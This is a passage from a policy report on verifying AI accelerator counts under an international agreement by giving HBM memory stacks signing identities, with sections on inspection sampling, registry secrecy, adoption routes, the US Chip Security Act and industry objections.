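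Baker uses the same formula to estimate how many chips inspectors would have to check under an agreement. Baker assumes that a serious violation would use 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year and that the world has 2.5 billion chips, a deliberately high figure. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detecting the violation. The actual number of chips is much lower. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. With that total, inspectors would need only about 4,650 checks a year for the same chance of detecting a violation that uses 10,000 chips. For comparison, Baker reports that the IAEA verified 25,000 seals in its 2019 and 2020 inspections.

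These figures assume that a check always recognises an irregular accelerator. If it does so only half the time, the number of checks needed rises from 299 to 598. Clerical errors can also cause false alarms. If one honest record in a thousand contains an error, 299 checks have a 26 percent chance of turning up at least one, so a single mismatch should prompt questions before any accusation.

### Why the sample must come from everywhere

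Getting access to a random sample of accelerators is much harder than calculating how many to check. The 3.8 million stacks in the example would fill 475,000 accelerators, ignoring later losses. Suppose 4,750 of these, or 1 percent, are irregular, and the operator hides nine-tenths of the irregular ones in buildings that inspectors may not enter. Only 475 irregular accelerators are then left where inspectors can check them, about 0.1 percent of all the accelerators there. The chance that 299 random checks find at least one drops from 95 to 26 percent. If the operator hides all 4,750, no number of checks elsewhere will find any.

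An operator can also spoil the sample at a site that inspectors may enter. It can say that the chosen accelerator left yesterday, move equipment to a room the inspectors have already seen, or offer a more convenient machine instead. Baker recommends short-notice inspections, guards at the exits during an inspection, and a minimum period that chips must stay at a site before being shipped on. The minimum period lets inspectors check a claim that an accelerator has just left against an earlier declaration.

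Enrolled keys also prevent an operator from having the same accelerators counted twice. If inspectors only counted accelerators, an operator could show them 1,000 in one city, then move the same 1,000 to another city and show them again. With enrolled keys, the operator would have to present 1,000 different identities at the second site.

Operators may fear that inspectors will claim to choose accelerators at random while targeting a secret project. To prevent this, the two sides can make the choice together. The inspector picks a secret random number and gives the operator its hash. The operator then names its own number, the inspector reveals the first one, and the sum of the two determines which accelerators to check. The operator can check the revealed number against the hash, and neither side can steer the result.

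### Remote, on-site and destructive checks

| | Remote attestation | On-site read-out | Destructive teardown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing per check once the base die contains signing logic | Travel, staff and some downtime | A whole accelerator and specialised laboratory work |
| Intrusiveness | The operator passes challenges to the host | Inspectors enter the site and connect equipment | Inspectors take hardware away and may learn trade secrets |
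| What it proves | An enrolled key answers, and its stack has power if the key is still secret | The accelerator in the room contains the enrolled stacks | How one stack was built and whether it matches its declared design |
| Main gap | The stack's location | Accelerators in other places | The honesty of the registry and the rest of the stacks |

Remote attestation takes few enough resources to run on every stack every day. Its main weakness is relaying, which inspectors can prevent on site by disconnecting the accelerator's server from the network, looking for hidden radio links and sending the challenge through their own equipment. Any valid answer must then come from inside the server. Older stacks have only a serial number, so inspectors would need control of the host or access to the test port to be confident that the number was genuine.

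Checking would cause little downtime. Baker cautiously assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. At that rate, 299 checks would use up 29,900 accelerator-days, or 0.017 percent of the about 173 million that a fleet of 475,000 has in a year. Operators may be more concerned about outsiders being near their servers than about the lost time.

A teardown reveals details of the silicon that no electrical reading can. In its study of the Micron stack, TechInsights used X-rays, cross-sections, electron microscopy and delayering, in which technicians strip the chip one layer at a time. It identified the DRAM's manufacturing process, which Micron calls D1β, and examined the TSV density, bonding materials and filler chemistry. An inspector could compare such findings with the maker's declared design. If someone had put undeclared core dies on a diverted base die, the process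 or materials might well reveal it.

But a teardown can't show whether the maker issued a second certificate for the same stack, and it's expensive. Memory rose to 63 percent of spending on AI-chip components by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so destroying the stacks alone destroys most of a package's component value. Tearing down 299 working accelerators a year would be hard to justify.

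Failed accelerators would be a cheaper source of samples. If 2 percent of the 475,000 accelerators broke each year, inspectors could choose from 9,500 that operators would not need returned. These would not be a fair sample, because an operator hiding something would not hand over incriminating units when they broke. Inspectors should take most of their teardown samples from failed accelerators and a few from working machines that they choose themselves.

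### Retiring a stack

The owner reports that an accelerator has reached the end of its life, and a recycling plant reports its destruction. Either could lie and sell the stacks. For chips in general, Baker suggests that inspectors watch the destruction or leave cameras at the plant. Owners could also be required to store old chips until they are obsolete, which would make it less important whether the chips are later destroyed.

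If the stacks still work, the inspector can send each one a final challenge before the machine crushes it, to confirm that the plant is destroying the right stacks. Broken stacks can't respond, so inspectors would have to rely on the package's markings, the pairing list and perhaps a repair attempt on a small sample. The registry should keep the keys of retired stacks permanently. If a challenge gets a valid response from a key whose stack was reported destroyed, somebody swapped the stack, extracted the key or falsified the report.

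### Keeping the registry's data secret

Companies guard much of what the registry would contain. Base-die counts and scrap records together reveal a foundry's yield, and sales records reveal how much memory each accelerator designer has bought. Locations may also be sensitive for governments. But Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of nuclear weapon bases.

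Hashing the serial numbers would not hide them, because there are only about 17.2 billion possible serial numbers for a known maker, plant and week. A computer that calculates a billion hashes per second could try them all in 17 seconds, or try those for every week of a year in about 15 minutes.

A hash of the stack's public key is much safer because nobody can list all the possible keys. The stack gives the inspector its public key, and the inspector looks up the key's hash. A matching entry confirms that the stack is valid and reveals nothing about stacks the inspector has not seen. The stack's owner and location can be stored next to the hash in encrypted form.

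Anyone who can see the whole list can still count the entries and learn how many stacks each maker has produced. Dummy entries would disguise the total, but each one would be a valid identity that an undeclared stack could use. A better option would be to keep the list in escrow, where a trusted body stores it and answers only specific questions. An inspector could ask whether a certain key is valid, scrapped or unknown, or request the entries for a randomly chosen site. Several governments could hold shares of the decryption key so that none could open the list alone.

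The American rule on HBM exports simply requires the exporter to keep a record of its count and give BIS a copy on demand. This works when the government has power over the exporter, but a foreign inspector would want stronger assurance that nobody had rewritten the record. Publishing a hash of the record every day could provide that assurance. The companies could also use multi-party computation to calculate the gap in the account together without revealing their totals. The result would only be as accurate as the numbers they entered, so someone would still have to count the physical wafers and scrap.

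Personal privacy should be a smaller concern. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests limiting chip tracking to types or quantities of chips that have less to do with individuals' private lives. Accelerators with HBM mostly belong to data-centre operators, so a memory registry would list few private individuals.

### Stacks that nobody declared

A registry can trace only declared stacks. There are two ways to detect an undeclared one. Inspectors may find it, for example in a seized shipment or at a suspicious site, and see that it has no valid entry. It may also leave a gap in the count at the foundry, the memory maker or the packaging plant. The gap shows that something is missing but not where it went, and a very careful cheat would avoid leaving one.

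Nuclear inspections have a similar history. According to Baker, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. But the system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The IAEA investigated hidden facilities in four states, in three of them mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. A memory registry would need similar help from spies, whistleblowers and satellites, and the right to inspect undeclared sites at short notice.

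The 4,750 accelerators from the worked example could be hard to find this way. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. If each accelerator used 1,200 watts, the maximum for a Blackwell, together they would need 5.7 megawatts. Newer models may use more, and cooling would add to the total, but an operator could split the accelerators between two buildings and keep each building well under 10 megawatts.

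For several years, accelerators that already exist would create more uncertainty than errors in the base-die count. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but roughly a million would still be unaccounted for. That is about 200 times the 4,750 accelerators that a 1 percent error in the base-die count could hide.

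States would have to declare their existing accelerators when they joined an agreement. Memory makers' old shipping records could help check these declarations, since even HBM2 and HBM3 stacks have serial numbers. If inspectors then tracked all new production, any stock of undeclared accelerators could not grow, and those accelerators would gradually break down or become obsolete.

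## Who would have to adopt the feature, and which memory it would miss

A registry can enrol a stack's key only if the stack has one, so somebody must first decide to put signing logic in the base die. JEDEC could add it to the HBM standard, an accelerator designer could order it in a custom base die, the memory makers could include it voluntarily, or a law could require it.

### Four routes and their lead times

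TrendForce's *Samsung's Custom HBM4E Design Reportedly Aimed for Mid-2026* (2026) cites Korean press reports that the industry expects HBM4E to launch in 2027 and HBM5 in 2029. The times in the table are estimates based on how long earlier steps took.

| Route | Who decides | Time to production | First memory it could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEDEC standard | JEDEC's member companies | 2 to 3 years | HBM5 |
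| Custom base die | The accelerator designer, with a memory maker and a foundry | About 2 years | Later custom HBM4E |
| Voluntary feature | Each memory maker | 2 to 3 years | HBM5 |
| American law | Congress and the Commerce Department | Up to 4 years after enactment | HBM5 or later |

JEDEC is best placed to give every stack the same commands for receiving a challenge and returning an answer. It announced in July 2024 that the HBM4 standard was nearly complete and published it nine months later. Micron began shipping HBM4 for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform in March 2026, 20 months after that announcement. If HBM5 follows the same timetable and ships in January 2029, its standard should be nearly complete by May 2027. A proposal for signing logic would have to reach JEDEC well before then.

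Agreement within JEDEC may also be difficult. In EE Times' *HBM Innovation Outpaces Standards Development* (2025), Khurram Malik of the chip designer Marvell says that consensus is hard to reach as the number of connections grows, and that NVIDIA is choosing custom memory because standards take too long. JEDEC does publish variants between generations, such as SPHBM4, a version of HBM4 for cheaper packages (Mujtaba, *JEDEC Approves SPHBM4 to Break HBM's Costly Packaging Bottleneck*). So JEDEC could define an optional identity command for HBM4E, but makers could leave it out.

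A custom base die needs agreement from fewer companies. Designing an HBM product takes about ten months, and engineers spend 60 to 70 percent of that time placing and connecting the circuits, so a customer must specify the signing logic in the first three or four months. Samsung aimed to finish its custom HBM4E design by June 2026, and SK hynix and Micron were on similar schedules, so it is probably too late to add the logic to the first custom dies. A customer who ordered signing logic in January 2027 could have a finished design by November. Samsung is leaving at least half a year between finishing its own design and producing its first samples, and customers must then test the stacks, so volume production might start in late 2028 or in 2029.

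Very few companies would decide whether to adopt the feature. Samsung has added 250 engineers for custom projects aimed at Google, Meta and NVIDIA. According to Semiconductor Engineering, in the most thorough customisation the accelerator's designers also create the logic die that replaces the base die, including its direct-access test ports. They could then choose both the signing circuit and how an inspector reaches it.

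Customisation could also produce many incompatible circuits. TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026) reports that Micron's Sumit Sadana predicts customers will not work with all three memory makers on every project, because designing and testing HBM costs too much. Each accelerator family might then have a different base die from one or two suppliers, and inspectors would need to evaluate each design separately.

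It is uncertain when custom dies will make up most of the market. According to Marvell, a Samsung executive at an event in late 2024 expected this by 2027 or 2028, and an SK hynix executive expected it around 2029. Samsung's forecast now looks early, since the company does not expect to ship its first custom samples until 2027.

Memory makers could add signing logic to their standard stacks without waiting for JEDEC by using the test port's free instruction codes. The obstacle is the design schedule, because Samsung's standard HBM4E reuses the HBM4 base die and SK hynix is already shipping HBM4E samples. The next major redesign is HBM5, for which Samsung plans a 2-nanometre base die, according to TrendForce. A maker could use signatures to reject warranty claims on counterfeit or salvaged stacks, but this is a weak reason to add a circuit that its customers have not ordered.

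### What the companies have announced

No memory maker, foundry or accelerator designer appears to have announced an identity or attestation function for an HBM base die by late 2026. Web searches for HBM with "root of trust", "attestation", "device identity" and "encryption" found no such product. The searches did not cover patents, research papers or news archives, and a company could be adding the function privately for one customer.

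According to Tom's Hardware, the HBM4 standard supports directed refresh management, which protects against row-hammer attacks, in which repeated access to some rows of memory corrupts neighbouring rows. This existing security feature does not identify the stack.

Tom's Hardware speculates in *Micron's HBM4E heralds a new era of customized memory for AI GPUs* that custom dies could include built-in security algorithms. Samsung plans to use the spare area in its base die first for the memory controller, according to Chips and Cheese. No company is known to be backing identity circuits.

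### The US Chip Security Act

The most advanced attempt to require security features in AI chips is the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the Senate in May 2025. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in every covered chip before export. The department would also have studied further features, including ways to verify workloads and to change how illegally acquired chips function. It would then have had two years to require any it found appropriate.

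A House committee approved the House version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June, its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a milder version to the annual defence bill. This text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), calls for reliable verification of whether a chip has reached a forbidden destination, but does not require a feature inside the chip. Exporters could instead use regular inspections of the customer's stock, or statements from a trusted American company that controls the chips. A third option is to measure how quickly a chip answers messages from a server at a known location.

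The Commerce Department would have to issue its final rule within a year of the bill's enactment. Within two years of enactment, it would assess whether stronger mechanisms were needed, and it could require them within another two years. If the bill became law in December 2026, a requirement for new hardware might therefore come as late as December 2030. The department could also keep a record of each exported product's location and user, which would be a national version of the registry that an agreement would need.

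By early December 2026, the act was close to becoming law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a controversy over NVIDIA's dealings with China had strengthened the push for stricter export rules. Eastland then reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to put the act into the final defence package. Her sources said the text had changed little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, though its final wording could still differ from the June text.

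### Whether the wording reaches memory

Both texts seem to cover memory, though neither mentions it. They define the covered products partly by entry 3A090 of the American export control list. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, part c of that entry has covered HBM with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre since December 2024. The figure for a standard HBM4 stack is about 14.5. Read literally, the act would therefore apply to HBM stacks exported on their own as well as to finished accelerators.

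Several provisions of the June text make it unlikely that this would lead to signing logic in the base die:

- The text does not direct the department to require location features that need physical changes to hardware. Signing logic used for this purpose would be such a change.
- Its requirements do not apply to a company that only fabricates a chip. TSMC would be exempt as the foundry, but SK hynix, Samsung and Micron design their stacks as well as make them.
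- It covers only products for data centres. HBM for AI accelerators should qualify, but a maker could dispute this for stacks that it sells for other uses.
- An exporter could comply with audits or inventories, which need no circuit at all.

The act might also miss some stacks that never pass through the United States. When SK hynix ships memory from South Korea to a packaging plant in Taiwan, the act applies only if American export law covers that foreign-made product. An international agreement would have a stronger legal basis if South Korea and Taiwan passed their own rules.

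American law already requires exporters to track HBM on paper. Under the December 2024 controls, they must identify HBM on the commercial invoice, as they must for controlled AI processors (Federal Register, 2024). The licence exception that requires exporters to count their stacks also bars sales to distributors, according to BIS, and the government expected it to produce only about ten notifications a year. These rules give governments a legal basis for tracking memory as a separate product, and a machine-readable identity would make the counts harder to falsify.

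### Objections and replies

No memory maker appears to have taken a public position on signing logic in the base die, so any objections have to be inferred partly from the debate about tracking processors and partly from the known costs of making HBM.

Testing would cost more than the signing block itself, because the block would fit into spare area on the base die. Jin Yokoyama of Advantest, which makes chip-testing machines, told EE Times that moving more logic into the base die already requires more advanced and flexible tests. Generating and enrolling a key would add another step for every stack. The three memory makers would accept the cost more easily if all of them had to pay it, because none would lose customers to a cheaper rival.

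**Yield.** A defect that would have been harmless in an empty part of the die could ruin a signing block there. Suppose the block occupies 2 square millimetres, or 0.02 square centimetres, and the process leaves 0.1 serious defects per square centimetre. A common estimate of the extra loss is:

1 − exp(−0.02 × 0.1) ≈ 0.002 = 0.2 percent

Of 4 million base dies, about 8,000 would then have a faulty signing block. The foundry should find most of these before stacking, when a failure wastes only one die. A failure in a finished stack also wastes all its core dies. Sadana estimates that each bit of HBM4E will displace nearly four bits of ordinary DRAM. SK hynix has shown a 48-gigabyte HBM4E stack, according to Wccftech's *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (2026), so discarding one would waste capacity that could have made almost 192 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Makers would want permission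 to sell stacks with good memory but a faulty signing block. An agreement could allow this only in small numbers and with extra inspections, because such stacks would be ideal for cheating.

**Liability.** A false alarm could make an honest exporter look like a smuggler. Under the June text, companies may have to tell the government when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, and a violation of the rules counts as a violation of export law. But the text requires the department to allow reasonable time for checks and repairs. The contract between the memory maker and the accelerator designer would also have to settle who pays when a stack stores data correctly but fails its identity check.

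The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, warned that hackers could exploit a security mechanism to locate chips in sensitive government and military systems, or even to disable the chips. It pointed to the Senate bill's study of ways to change a chip's functions. The June text partly addresses this objection because it does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing or features that undermine cybersecurity. A base die that only signs challenges would have no information about its location and would need no command to shut down the memory. But the signing function would share the test port with functions that can reroute connections, so designers would have to keep the two strictly separate.

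An industry group that includes NVIDIA called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland. NVIDIA has since weakened this argument. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 processors and lets NVIDIA verify their identity and location, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. It is evidence that tracking can work with cooperative customers, but weaker evidence that it can work against smugglers, who would not install the software.

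China's government has objected to tracking features in American chips. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a processor made for the Chinese market, and cited American proposals to track chips. NVIDIA replied that its chips contained no back doors. The worry remains because buyers cannot easily check a closed design, and a law such as the Chip Security Act gives them reason to expect tracking features in future.

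An agreement that included China could address this better than an American export rule could. Under it, China could examine the signing block's design, help control the issuing keys and inspect American data centres on the same terms. China would still have to trust foreign factories to build the approved circuit. If the signing block first appeared as an American export control, it would be much harder to present later as neutral, which is a reason for JEDEC or a group of governments to define it.

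Buyers who dislike tracking might turn to suppliers without it. The June text lets the department waive its requirements if they place an undue burden on American companies, among other conditions. It also calls for the department to consider looser export limits for chips with security mechanisms, which could make the feature a selling point. Memory makers might accept signing logic more readily if it sped up export approval.

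### Older stacks, other makers and other memory

Even immediate adoption would leave a large stock of memory without keys. If the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count had only four stacks each on average, they would contain about 81 million stacks. HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E stacks have serial numbers, but nobody can add signing logic to them. Micron was still making HBM3E in high volume in August 2026, months after it began shipping HBM4, so manufacturers would probably keep making stacks without keys for some time after the first HBM5.

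These stacks would remain useful into the early 2030s. If accelerators with signing memory arrived in January 2029, the previous generation would remain useful for frontier work until between late 2031 and late 2032, based on the estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years that Petrie and Aarne cite. Those older accelerators could run existing models and train smaller ones for longer.

If SK hynix alone adopted the feature, it would cover much of the new production. The company had 64 percent of HBM revenue, according to figures EE Times published in August 2025, though that share has probably changed now that Samsung and Micron also supply HBM4 to NVIDIA. But a buyer who wanted to avoid the feature could order from Samsung or Micron, so partial adoption would mainly help to trace memory sold to buyers who had no reason to avoid it.

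The Chinese memory maker CXMT could stay outside the scheme. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* reports that Chinese companies have bought tools to develop HBM at home and have continued to acquire foreign HBM through loopholes in the export controls. The MATCH Act, an American bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), would restrict CXMT's access to such tools. It is uncertain how many HBM stacks CXMT can make. If it succeeds in making them, China could build accelerators whose processors and memory both come from companies outside the scheme, and no American or Korean rule would put a key in them. An agreement with China should therefore require CXMT to enrol its stacks too. Without China's participation, the scheme could trace foreign memory that reaches Chinese accelerators but not memory made in China.

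Some accelerators do not use HBM. Lower-tier graphics processors use GDDR, a fast memory in separate chips, and Intel's planned Crescent Island has up to 480 gigabytes of low-power DRAM. The industry analyst Baron Fung told EE Times that HBM is essential for the highest performance, so these products would be a poor choice for the largest training runs. They could still run finished models in large numbers. An agreement that limited only accelerators with HBM would also encourage designers to make better ones without it.

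### Memory or processor

The processor is a better place than the memory for the first identity, partly because many data-centre processors already have a root of trust. A processor can also report the software it runs and answer a remote inspector over the network, whereas a standard HBM stack relies on the host to relay every message. Most importantly, a software update can bring processors already in data centres into a tracking scheme, as Fleet Intelligence does, while the first HBM stacks that can sign are probably at least two years away.

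A second identity in the memory therefore adds little if the accelerator stays intact and the inspectors trust its designer. Relaying would defeat both identities.

An identity in the memory is worth its cost when the stack is not attached to a trusted processor. Before a stack is packaged with a processor, and after it is salvaged from one, only the stack itself can carry the identity. If Huawei or another designer outside an agreement put registered stacks into its own accelerators, inspectors could not rely on the processor to identify the memory. Investigators who obtained one of these accelerators might still read the memory through a test port and learn which buyer had diverted it. This alone would justify reliable serial numbers, and signing logic if counterfeiters were likely to copy the numbers.

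A second identity also helps when governments do not trust the processor's designer. Suppose a state has a 10 percent chance of extracting the processor's key and the same chance of extracting the keys of the memory stacks beside it. If the two attacks are independent, its chance of succeeding at both is 1 percent. The benefit shrinks if the processor and the stacks use the same signing design, since one flaw could then expose the keys of both.

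Custom base dies are the fastest route to memory that can sign, but the accelerator designer would decide what goes into them. If NVIDIA specified the signing logic in both the processor and the base die, a government that distrusted NVIDIA would gain little from the second signature. A signing block that the memory makers design and certify to a JEDEC standard would take longer to arrive but would give inspectors a more independent check.
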